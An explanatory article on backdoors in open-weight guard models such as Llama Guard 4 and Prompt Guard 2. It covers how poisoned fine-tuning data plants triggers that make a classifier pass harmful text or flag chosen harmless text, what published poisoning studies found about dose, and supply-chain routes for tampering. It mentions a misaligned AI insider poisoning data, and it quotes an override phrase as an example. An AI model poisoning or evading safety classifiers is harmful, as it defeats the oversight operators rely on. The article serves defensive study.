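# Backdoors in open safety classifiers and their fine-tuned derivatives

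## What are open safety classifiers, and what is a backdoor in one?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers use one to screen what users send to a chatbot or other AI application, what the application sends back, or both. Some companies publish their guard models as open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produced), run the model on their own hardware and modify it. Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard are two well-known open families.

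A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that changes a model's output when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a guard model can add the trigger to text the model would normally flag, and the model will classify it as safe. The model still works as usual on text without the trigger.

### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose a company runs a support assistant built on a large language model (LLM), and a customer pastes in an email and asks for a summary. The application first sends the pasted text to Prompt Guard, which scores it for attempts to hijack the assistant, such as an instruction buried in the email to forward the customer's records. If the score is low, Llama Guard checks the request against a list of hazards. The LLM receives the request only if it passes both checks. After the LLM writes a summary, Llama Guard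 checks that too. If any of the three checks flags the text as unsafe, the application shows a refusal instead.

Not every operator runs all three checks. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes the trade-off between screening inputs and screening outputs. Input screening stops harmful requests before the LLM processes them. Output screening gives the LLM a chance to handle a bad request well, so the user loses a reply only when the reply itself is unsafe. In some internal tests, Meta found that input screening reduced violations more than output screening did, but also raised the refusal rate more.

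### Two designs

Llama Guard is an LLM. To make version 4, Meta took a larger pre-trained model, Llama 4 Scout, removed most of its internal sub-networks and trained the remaining 12 billion parameters on labelled safety examples. Software inserts the conversation and a list of hazard categories into a fixed template, and the model continues the text with either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Thirteen of the fourteen categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium, and range from violent crime to false information about elections. Meta added the other category, which covers abuse of code-running tools. The model accepts both images and text and fits on a single GPU.

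Prompt Guard is an encoder, a model that converts text into numbers and computes a score from them without generating words. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* covers two sizes, 86 million and 22 million parameters, both built on Microsoft's DeBERTa models. Llama Guard 4 is about 140 times the size of the larger one. Prompt Guard takes in at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so an operator has to split longer documents and scan each piece. It outputs a label, benign or malicious, with a probability.

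The two models also detect different things. Prompt Guard looks for prompt attacks, which Meta defines narrowly. A text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override the instructions an LLM has already received, whether or not the request is harmful and whether or not the attempt would work. Under that definition, a bare request to ignore previous instructions is malicious even though it would hurt nobody, and a plainly worded question about making a bomb is benign because it contains no override. Llama Guard labels the same question unsafe, under indiscriminate weapons, and Meta's model card uses it as the worked example. An operator who wants to catch both prompt attacks and harmful requests therefore needs both models.

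Meta released Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 on 29 April 2025 (Hugging Face, 2025). They are old by the standards of the field, but they still appear to be the newest versions. In August 2026, Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* presented both as current in a menu that already included Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model Meta released that month. That model's card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), recommends deploying it with additional guardrails, but the list of released files contains no new guard model. The newest versions are not necessarily the most used. Meta advises developers to replace the first Prompt Guard, yet its download counter on Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* stood at about 4.5 million in September 2026.

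The main current alternatives are Mistral's Shieldstral (3 billion parameters), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (20 and 120 billion), Musubi's PolicyLM (1.7 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen Guard family. Several of these take their rules from the operator. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) turned moderation into a yes-or-no question that the operator writes. The models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* reason from a policy supplied with each request. PolicyLM returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of a written policy, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. An operator of such a model can change the rules by editing a sentence, without retraining. But the edit doesn't change the weights, so it gives no assurance that a backdoor in them is gone.

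### Adapting a guard model

Operators adapt the weights of other guard models, and often of these too, by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Meta encourages this for Prompt Guard, saying that examples from the operator's own field improve accuracy and reduce false alarms. In *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, a developer who publishes as Johnnyagah fine-tuned the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 on 12,858 samples, drawn from three public security datasets with some synthetic text added, and put the result online for others to download. A model made from another in this way is called a derivative.

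Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Training an adapter instead takes fewer computing resources. In the most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weight matrix W stays frozen and training produces two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted layer then uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The adapter is therefore a small file that people can share separately from the base model, though they need the base model to use it.

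### Counting the errors

A guard model can be wrong in two directions. The miss rate (false negative rate) is the share of harmful inputs that it labels safe. The false alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of harmless inputs that it labels unsafe. For English text, checked on the output side, Meta gives Llama Guard 4 a recall of 69%, which is a miss rate of 31%, and a false alarm rate of 11%. Applied to an invented batch of 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, those rates give these counts:

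| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 99 | 801 | 900 |

The miss rate is 31/100 and the false alarm rate is 99/900. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model labels correctly, is (69 + 801)/1,000, or 87%. A classifier that labelled every text safe would score 90% on this batch. Clean accuracy depends heavily on the mix of texts, and when harmful ones are rare it is a poor measure of how many of them get through. Of the 168 texts that the model flagged, 99 were harmless.

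Error rates also depend on the test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guard models on 79,331 samples, found that Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, caught 84% of unsafe content, while larger models including the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard missed up to 75%. The difference from Meta's 31% is probably due partly to different definitions of "unsafe". For instance, the benchmark includes profanity, which none of Llama Guard's fourteen categories covers. But even by Meta's figures, an untampered Llama Guard misses nearly one in three harmful English texts, so an operator who finds a harmful text labeled "safe" in the logs has no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

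A decision threshold is the score above which the application treats a text as unsafe. Lowering it catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Prompt Guard outputs a probability, so the operator chooses the threshold explicitly. Llama Guard normally outputs only a verdict in words, so Mozilla.ai's documentation for a software wrapper around the model, *Llama Guard*, lists no score. An operator who wants a threshold can set one on the probability that the model assigned to the word "unsafe".

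Meta's comparison of its two generations of Prompt Guard shows how much depends on the threshold. One common summary of a classifier is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. On English prompts the two AUCs were close, at 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the 86-million-parameter second version. But when Meta set each model's threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%. Anyone comparing a suspect model with a clean one should therefore first set both to the same false alarm rate. Otherwise a shift in the threshold can be mistaken for a change in the model, or hide one.

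### What makes something a backdoor

Let f be the model, x an input, and g(x, t) the same input with the trigger t worked into it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the standard way to backdoor an LLM. The attacker pairs triggered inputs g(x, t) with the outputs they want, and the model trains on these pairs along with its clean data. The finished model responds normally to x but gives the attacker's output for g(x, t). When a backdoored guard model classifies harmful texts, f(x) is "unsafe" about as often as it would be in a clean model, but f(g(x, t)) is "safe" far more often than it should be.

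The trigger can be a rare token, a phrase or, as *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes, a semantic pattern. A semantic trigger is a subject or theme that an attacker can word in many ways, so a filter may have no fixed string to search for. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. This is the most practical method because they need to control only a small part of the training data. An attacker who has the weights can also edit them directly.

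Attack success rate measures how well a backdoor works. It is the share of harmful inputs containing the trigger that the guard model labels safe. If someone adds the trigger to the 100 harmful texts in the table and the model labels 95 of them safe, the attack success rate is 95%. The model would have labeled 31 of those 95 safe without the trigger, so the backdoor accounts for the other 64. A reported success rate therefore means little without the model's miss rate. The counts in the table stay the same because none of the original 1,000 texts contained the trigger. For this reason, typical evaluations can fail to detect a backdoor, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out.

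People often use the word for other faults, and the remedies differ.

Backdoors are most often confused with evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for an input that it misclassifies, perhaps by rewording a request, spacing it oddly or switching languages. Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 may be vulnerable to such attacks, and every classifier is to some extent. From the outside, a jailbreak phrase that works on many requests looks just like a backdoor trigger. The phrase exploits a natural weakness if it would also fool a model trained in the same way without the attacker's interference; otherwise, somebody planted the weakness. This test is clear in principle, but an operator who has downloaded a single finished model rarely has an untampered version for comparison.

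Malware in a model file is different from a backdoor. Some older file formats, notably those based on Python's pickle, can carry code that runs on the user's computer when the file loads. The code causes the harm, even if the model's predictions are sound. The safetensors format, in which Meta distributes both guard models, removes this risk by storing only numbers and their descriptions. It does not prevent backdoors, because a backdoored model can be stored as a valid file of ordinary-looking numbers, with no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect.

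Fine-tuning can also severely degrade a guard model's performance without an attacker, if the training data is too scarce, badly labelled or unbalanced. This damage is usually broad, and a decent test set will reveal it as a higher miss rate or false alarm rate on ordinary text. A backdoor leaves those rates roughly unchanged. A derivative that has become visibly worse may also have a backdoor.

### Why the guard model is a bad place for one

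Operators install a guard model because they don't fully trust the LLM, the users or the documents that pass between them. The rest of the application then relies on the guard model's verdict. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to exploit this reliance. In experiments on Llama Guard 4, both worked with about 1% of the training data poisoned.

One use of a backdoor is to let harmful text through. The attacker adds the trigger to a request that the guard model would otherwise block, and the request reaches the LLM. The LLM may still refuse, or a check on its output may catch what the input check missed. But if the same guard model does both checks, they are less independent than they look. Llama Guard classifies a reply in the context of the prompt that produced it, so a trigger in the prompt is part of the model's input both times. An operator would have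 to measure whether the trigger works as well the second time.

The other is to block harmless text of a chosen kind. Huang and colleagues made the classifier flag innocent questions on a single academic subject, in a single file format or about a single named company, mostly with little effect on other text. (They use "backdoor" only for the attack that lets harmful text through, but this one also relies on a hidden rule tied to a chosen feature.) A company could use this attack to make somebody else's chatbot block any mention of a competitor. The narrower the target, the less likely the operator is to notice. Widespread false alarms are easier to notice, but they can also do damage, because an operator who raises the threshold to get rid of them lets more real attacks through, with no trigger required.

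## How does poisoned training data plant a backdoor, and how little of it is enough?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights so that its outputs match the labels on its training examples as closely as possible. It treats an attacker's labels the same as a careful annotator's. If a few examples pair the same unusual feature with the same wrong label, the easiest way to fit them is often to learn the pairing as a rule, which creates a backdoor.

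### One rare feature and one weight

A classifier far simpler than Llama Guard is enough to show the principle. Suppose it gives each text the score

s = h + w·r

Here h is the ordinary evidence of harm, which the classifier already computes well. The number r is 1 if the text contains a particular rare feature and 0 otherwise. The weight w starts at 0 because the feature has nothing to do with harm. The classifier turns the score into a probability of "unsafe", 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and flags the text when that probability exceeds 50%, which happens when s is above 0. A plainly harmful text with h = 4 gets a probability of 98.2%.

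An attacker now takes k harmful texts, works the feature into each, labels them all safe and adds them to the n clean examples. As before, f is the classifier and g(x, t) is the text x with the trigger t worked in. The loss, the total error that training minimises, then has a clean part and a poisoned part:

L = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(f(g(xⱼ, t)), safe)

The sum over i covers the n clean examples with their labels yᵢ, and the sum over j covers the k poisoned ones. The penalty ℓ for an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave that example's label.

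For a clean harmful text with h = 4, the penalty is 0.018. For the same text with the trigger added and a "safe" label, it is 4.018, about 220 times as large. If 10 of these poisoned examples are mixed with 1,000 clean ones that each have a penalty of 0.018, the poisoned examples make up about 1% of the data but account for 69% of the loss.

Training can shrink the poisoned part by lowering h for harmful texts in general, but this would make the classifier worse on the clean harmful texts and so raise the clean part. Lowering w shrinks the poisoned part without changing the clean part, because clean texts have r = 0 and w doesn't enter their scores. The table shows one harmful text with h = 4 as w falls.

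| Weight w | Probability of "unsafe" without the trigger | Probability of "unsafe" with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| −2 | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| −4 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| −6 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| −8 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The middle column stays constant, so the backdoor can't be detected from clean accuracy. The last column changes unevenly. At w = −2, the weight is halfway to the value that flips this text's label, but the classifier still flags the text. The stronger a text's evidence of harm, the later its label flips. Across a whole test set, attack success should therefore stay near zero at small doses and then rise steeply.

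The poisoned examples must share a feature that few correctly labelled harmful texts contain. Suppose that m clean harmful texts, labelled unsafe, also contain the feature. If these and the k poisoned texts all have the same h, the value of w that minimises the loss gives each a probability of m/(m + k), the share labelled unsafe. With 25 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the probability approaches zero. With 25 clean ones it is 50%, and with 75 it is 75%, so the classifier still flags the text. A rare feature suits an attacker because m is close to zero. If the 25 poisoned texts had nothing in common, their wrong labels would be label noise, since no single weight could fit them all.

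The toy classifier leaves out factors that make the attack harder in practice. With unlimited training, a single poisoned example would eventually push w low enough. Real training stops after a limited number of updates and often penalises large weights, so the attack needs a minimum amount of poisoned data, which only experiments can determine. A language model also has no weight dedicated to the trigger. It must detect the trigger using weights that serve other purposes too, and the feature it learns to detect may not be exactly the one the attacker intended.

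Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, traces the method to BadNets (2017). In that work, Gu and colleagues made small changes to an image classifier's training data so that it misclassified pictures carrying a trigger but stayed accurate on clean ones. Dai and colleagues extended the method to text classifiers in 2019, and Chen and colleagues extended it to pre-trained language models in 2021.

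### Dose and effect on a small classifier

Lelle's own experiment, reported in a single-author preprint, varies the number of poisoned prompts in unusually fine steps. Much like Prompt Guard, the classifier labels prompts as injection attempts or benign. It consists of a general-purpose language model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and a LoRA adapter trained on 546 labelled prompts. To poison the training data, Lelle copied some of the injection prompts, added a trigger phrase to the copies, relabelled them benign and mixed them in with the originals. Lelle then added the trigger to the 60 injection prompts in the test set and measured attack success on them, so each prompt accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the success rate.

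With 10 poisoned examples, the classifier missed one of the 60, as did an unpoisoned version, but with 25 it missed all 60. Ordinary testing would not have distinguished the unpoisoned version from the one with 25 poisoned examples, because both had a clean accuracy of 95.7% and caught 91.7% of injection prompts without the trigger. Even with 50 poisoned examples, clean accuracy was 94.8%, which is one test prompt fewer.

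Each of those figures comes from a single training run. To see what happens between 10 and 25 poisoned examples, Lelle trained 30 more adapters, three for each count from 15 to 24. Mean attack success was 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19, 73% with 20 and 92% with 23. The toy classifier predicts this steep rise, but the rise wasn't smooth. With 22 examples the mean dropped to 69%, and the three runs differed widely.

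Lelle attributes this spread to which prompts happened to receive the trigger, and infers that an attacker would gain by choosing them well. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because the random seed that selected the prompts also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Either of those could have caused the spread.

The counts in Lelle's paper are safer to cite than the percentages. Lelle gives 25 poisoned examples as 4.2% of the training set, but 25 out of 571 is 4.4%. The 4.2% figure matches 23 examples divided by the 546 clean ones.

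Lelle repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using the same prompts and trigger. The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5 billion parameters | Attack success, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% (mean of three) |
| 10 | 1.7% (one run) | 85% (mean of three) |
| 15 | 31% (mean of three) | 96% (mean of three) |
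| 20 | 73% (mean of three) | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

The paper's list of contributions reports 58% for the larger model with five examples, but that was the best of three runs, and the other two reached 3% and 15%. The gap between the models at 10 examples is still far too large for such variation between runs to explain. The larger model was also slightly more accurate on clean prompts, at 97% to 98%, so better task performance did not indicate resistance to the attack.

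Other changes to the setup made the same number of poisoned examples less reliable. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, 25 poisoned examples produced attack success of about 97%, 90% and 30% in three runs, and a repeat evaluation of the same adapters gave somewhat lower figures. The backdoor was also less well hidden on this model, since mean clean accuracy was 94.8% with the poison and 98.0% without it, a difference of about four prompts in a test set of 116. On the smaller Qwen model, an adapter half the size reached only 53% attack success, with no visible loss of clean accuracy, while one twice the size reached 100%. A longer trigger made of common words averaged 79% attack success.

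These results come from one dataset and a small test set. Lelle also built the classifiers from general-purpose models, not existing guard models. The results show how little poisoned data can be enough, but the figure of 25 was measured in one configuration and shouldn't be assumed to hold for Llama Guard or Prompt Guard.

### What the model learns as the trigger

An attacker chooses a trigger phrase, but the training data doesn't determine which part of it activates the backdoor. Lelle tested this by trying 42 phrases on the backdoored classifiers, some similar to the trigger and some unrelated.

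On the smaller Qwen model with 25 poisoned examples, the effective trigger was a single rare token inside the phrase. New phrases that contained the token worked 81% to 92% of the time, depending on how closely they otherwise followed the original. Phrases with the same structure but a different word in that position worked about 20% of the time. With fewer poisoned examples, the backdoor was narrower. At 20 examples, the exact phrase worked 53% of the time and related phrases 26%. Lelle suggests that the model first does something close to memorising the phrase, then learns the simpler rule of responding to the token as it sees more poisoned examples, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

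Llama 3.2 learned a different rule from the same poisoned data, in which the effective trigger was the common word that began the phrase. In the two runs where the attack succeeded, almost any prefix that started with the same token worked (84% to 90% on average), even a string of unrelated rare words, while other prefixes worked 6% to 10% of the time. A backdoor this broad is also a problem for the attacker, because harmful texts from people who know nothing about it will get past the classifier whenever they start with that word, and an operator may notice the extra misses.

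With the longer trigger, the smaller Qwen model behaved differently again. Close variants of the phrase worked 58% to 70% of the time, and nothing else did much better than on a clean classifier. Lelle has no explanation for which feature a given model will pick. That is awkward for a defender, because even someone who knew the trigger phrase could not say in advance which other texts would set off the backdoor. (Lelle also built detectors for these backdoors, with mixed results.)

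Huang and colleagues used themes and styles, rather than particular words, as triggers for Llama Guard 4. In one experiment, the original wording of the trigger made the model miss 96% of harmful requests, and a related wording absent from the training data made it miss 98%. In another, they worked a theme into jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. Adding names associated with the theme raised the miss rate from 5% to 15%, while rewriting the jailbreak around the theme raised it to 55%. A classifier that had merely memorised a list of names would probably not have shown that difference.

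Huang and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations. In the upper layers, adding the trigger to harmful requests moved their representations towards the region where the model represents harmless text, while adding a random string of equal length did not. So the backdoor alters how the model represents the text before it reaches a verdict, not just the last step, where w acts in the toy classifier. In the toy's terms, this is closer to a change in h that occurs only when r = 1.

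### Larger training sets

A training set of 546 examples is small compared with those in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which had about 8,000 to 33,000. Constitutional classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples that another model generates from a written statement of what is prohibited. The work, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, addresses the risk that an insider, either a person or a misaligned AI system, could alter the training data before the company deploys the classifier.

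The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an adapter trained to recognise requests for help with biological harm. The researchers set each classifier's decision threshold so that it flagged 1% of about 5,000 harmless queries. They added 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples to training sets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, and ran each combination three times. Thirty-two poisoned examples, which made up 0.4% of the smallest training set and 0.1% of the largest, were enough to bring attack success close to 100% at every size.

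Bowers and colleagues conclude that a small, constant number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of training set size. But because the number of poisoned examples tested doubles at each step, the experiment would miss an increase in the required number from 20 to 30 as the clean data grew. The results more firmly support the claim that doubling the training set doesn't double the number needed.

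Some of the backdoors made a classifier worse at catching harmful requests whose surrounding text partly resembled the trigger, even though it caught plain ones as well as before. Clean texts in the toy classifier have r = 0 exactly, but in a real model a text can partly resemble the trigger, and the backdoor then affects its score. Under other training conditions this effect was often small or absent, so its absence doesn't show that a classifier has no backdoor. The researchers also measured the effect with fixed sets of attacks, and they note that human testers who adapt their attacks as they go might have noticed a decline that these sets did not reveal.

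When the researchers required a more selective backdoor in the Qwen classifier, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 32 to 256. They also poisoned a version of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model trained on the company's internal data for screening out help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With 32 poisoned examples, this internal classifier let through 67 of 100 harmful test inputs containing the trigger, and with 128 it let through all 100. These runs also required a more selective backdoor, so the fair comparison is with the 256 examples used for Qwen. The internal classifier needed at most half as many, but each of its results comes from one training run, which is too few to rank the two classifiers. Neither poisoned version of the internal classifier became much easier to attack without the trigger.

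### Llama Guard 4 itself

The experiments of Huang and colleagues (ICML 2026) bear most directly on open guard models because the team fine-tuned the published Llama Guard 4. Their training set had 6,000 examples, half jailbreaks and half ordinary user requests. They aimed to poison 1%, or about 60 examples, but some attempts failed, so the actual number was somewhat lower.

The attack that lets harmful text through worked better with some trigger themes than with others. With the trigger present, poisoned classifiers missed 96% of plainly worded harmful requests for one theme, 87% for another and 73% for a third. A classifier fine-tuned on clean data missed 6% of the same requests for the second theme, so the poison accounts for nearly all of the effect there. Results on jailbreaks varied more. With the third theme, the poisoned model missed between 22% and 66% of two kinds of jailbreak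 but none of another kind. When the poisoned examples reached the training set by a different route, at the same dose, the model missed more jailbreaks (94% to 100%) than plain requests (62% to 63%).

The attacker in these experiments had less freedom than the one in the toy example, and could change only texts that would be labelled "unsafe", without changing any labels. A backdoor was still possible because, if a concept appears only in safe training examples and similar texts without it are labelled unsafe, a classifier can learn to treat the concept as a sign of safety. Checking that every harmful text in the training set is labelled correctly would therefore not rule out poisoning.

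Huang and colleagues report that the same kind of backdoor also worked in the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2. That model is a small encoder, so the weakness is evidently not limited to large generative guard models.

The opposite attack, which blocks harmless text of a chosen kind, was at least as effective. For four of the five targeted text formats, the poisoned model flagged every harmless question in that format, and for the fifth, plain text, it flagged 91%. A clean model flagged almost none. On a separate set of questions not used in the poisoning, false alarm rates for the targeted format were between 85% and 100%.

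Academic subjects were harder to isolate. False alarms reached 98% for professional law and 96% for econometrics but only 47% for high-school biology, averaging 78% across five subjects. Questions on other subjects raised alarms 4.7% of the time on average, although the econometrics attack also caused false alarms on related quantitative subjects. An attack could also target a company's product name. In one experiment, 95% of harmless queries mentioning a particular chatbot raised an alarm, compared with under 12% of queries about its competitors. With different training choices, around half of the competitor queries raised alarms too, which an operator would be much more likely to notice.

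The paper gives conflicting false alarm rates for attacks on everyday text in general. Its main text gives up to 88% with 1% of the data poisoned, while the chart's caption gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned. The attack clearly does damage, since a clean model flagged only about 1% to 3% of the same everyday text, but neither figure is reliable enough to quote for how much.

The three studies compare as follows.

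| Study | Model trained | Training set | Poisoned examples | Measured effect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 546 clean prompts | 10; 25 | 1.7%; 100% attack success | Single runs at these doses; 60 triggered test prompts; one dataset |
| Bowers and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | About 8,000 to 33,000 examples | 32 | About 100% attack success | One trigger; widely spaced doses |
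| Bowers and colleagues | Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's internal data | 32; 128 | 67 of 100; 100 of 100 harmful inputs let through | Single runs; a more selective backdoor |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 6,000 examples | About 60 at most | Up to 96% misses with the trigger; up to 100% false alarms on the chosen target | One size of training set; strong variation between targets |

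### A number or a percentage?

Lelle and Huang et al. both report the amount of poison as a percentage, but neither varied the amount of clean data, so their results can't show whether an attacker would need ten times as much poison for a training set ten times as large.

The largest test of how little poisoned data is enough is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were too few at any model size, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training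 text.

In this comparison, the larger models also had more clean data, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Lelle's two Qwen models suggest that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples, and Bowen and colleagues (2024) came to a similar conclusion about poisoning in general. Dilution by clean data could have made the attack harder while model size made it easier, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

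Souly and colleagues ran other experiments that separate the two. They trained their two smaller sizes of model on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. They also took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, while varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, whatever share of the data they made up. (Packing many of them into the same training step did raise the number needed.)

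In the experiment closest to a guard model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. They held the model fixed and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, which made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused when a request contained only a lookalike of the trigger. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. A hundredfold range of clean data on a fixed model is much stronger evidence than the fourfold range in Bowers and colleagues' work, though the model was a chatbot learning when to refuse and not a classifier.

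The toy classifier suggests that whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters depends on how training length is set. If training makes a fixed number of passes through the whole dataset, each poisoned example lowers w the same number of times however much clean data there is, so the number matters. If training stops after a fixed number of updates, adding clean data means that fewer of those updates use poisoned examples, so the percentage matters. In Souly and colleagues' main comparisons, training runs were longer for larger datasets, so their result may not apply to an operator who always trains for the same number of updates.

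The number of poisoned documents needed is also only roughly constant across model sizes. With 250 documents, the smallest model's output degraded only about half as much as that of the others, judging by the charts published with Anthropic's summary of the study. With 500, the difference disappeared. Anthropic, which took part in the research, also cautioned that the pattern might not hold for still larger models or for harder behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails. Later results from Bowers and colleagues partly address the concern about guardrails, but only for poison in the fine-tuning data. Neither team tested whether a guard model could inherit a backdoor from poison in its base model's original training text.

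The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies with the model, the trigger and the training method. In Lelle's experiments, 25 examples gave 100% attack success on one model, between 30% and 97% on another of similar size, 79% with a different trigger and 53% with a smaller adapter. Fifteen were enough on the 7-billion-parameter model. Bowers and colleagues needed 32 for one backdoor and 256 for a more selective one on the same base model. The evidence supports a constant number only in the sense that, for a given model, trigger and training method, adding clean data does little to raise the number needed. For fine-tuned guard models, the numbers that worked reliably ranged from 15 to a few hundred, and nobody has shown a lower limit that would hold for all of them.

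Percentages are most misleading when applied from a small dataset to a large one. Lelle's ratio of 25 poisoned examples in 571 would imply that an attacker needs more than 1,400 in a training set of 33,000, but Bowers and colleagues needed 32. The models and triggers differ, but not nearly enough to make the percentage a useful guide.

The error would matter to anyone who checks training data by reading a random sample. If an attack required poisoning 4.4% of the data, a reviewer who read 100 examples would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. With 32 poisoned examples, the chance is about 33% in a set of 8,000 and about 9% in a set of 33,000. The reviewer would still have to recognise the example as poison rather than an annotator's mistake.

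## Why are open-weight safety classifiers exposed?

An attacker can tamper with an open-weight guard model at several steps before an operator downloads it. The developer may train the model on datasets that strangers compiled, which an attacker can poison. Other strangers may then fine-tune, compress or re-upload the model, and each step gives an attacker another chance to alter its weights.

| Point in the chain | Who could interfere | Access needed | What the operator would see |
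|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who contributes to a dataset that the developer uses | An account on a data-sharing site | The developer's genuine release |
| The developer's training run | An employee, contractor or intruder | Permission to change the data, code or weights | The developer's genuine release |
| Fine-tune or adapter | Its publisher, or someone who poisoned the publisher's data | An account on a model-sharing site | A derivative with normal accuracy |
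| Quantised copy | Whoever made the copy | The same | A smaller file whose numbers differ from the original's anyway |
| Repository name | Someone who registers a similar or abandoned name | The same | A familiar name, or one very close to it |
| Template | Anyone who redistributes the model | The same, plus a text editor | The original weights, and normal verdicts unless the trigger is present |

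The last four rows require little more than a free account. The first two are harder to exploit but can affect far more operators, because the fault is in the developer's own release.

### Before the release

Meta trained both generations of Prompt Guard partly on open-source datasets, which contain web text, ordinary user prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injections. It added synthetic attacks and examples from its own attempts to break earlier versions. Someone who contributes to one of the public datasets, or publishes a new one that looks useful, could therefore influence the model without access to Meta. A few dozen poisoned examples can be enough, but getting them into the training data is harder. Meta's model cards don't name the datasets, so outsiders can't check the data and an attacker can't be sure that Meta will use a given dataset. The attacker also can't be sure that the poisoned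 examples will survive Meta's filtering.

A backdoor can pass from one model to its successor if both are trained on the same poisoned data. Meta built Llama Guard 4 on a new base model but reused the training data of two Llama Guard 3 models, adding multilingual text and examples with several images. Replacing a backdoored guard model with its successor therefore may not remove the backdoor.

An insider, the attacker in Bowers and colleagues' experiments, can directly change the data the developer will use, without having to guess which data that is. The operator would then download the developer's real release from the developer's real account, so any check that the file matches the release would pass.

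### Fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies

After the release, anyone can publish a modified version. Meta's licence permits this and requires the name of a distributed derivative to begin with "Llama", so a name that begins this way doesn't mean that Meta made the model. Meta asks people to log in, accept the licence and give personal details before they download the originals, so some developers may prefer a copy from someone else that doesn't require these steps.

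Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, lists known derivatives on each model's page. Meta's pages for three of its guard models gave these counts on 3 June 2026:

| Model | Downloads in the previous month | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Quantised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (86 million parameters) | 897,744 | 5 | None listed | 2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million) | 147,935 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
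| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 154,991 | None listed | None listed | 1 |

That makes 20 listed derivatives, against about 1.2 million downloads of the originals in a month. Older models have more derivatives. In April 2025, tensorblock's *Llama Guard 3 8B GGUF*, a community page for one compressed copy, listed 15 quantised versions of that model, but the copy had only 38 downloads in the previous month. Public derivatives therefore look like a minor route for backdoors to reach operators of Meta's guard models, for now.

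The counts are incomplete, however. A derivative appears in the list only if its uploader names the parent model, and fine-tunes that companies keep private don't appear. The download figures don't measure how many users a model has, and they change quickly. The figure for the first Prompt Guard had risen about fivefold by September.

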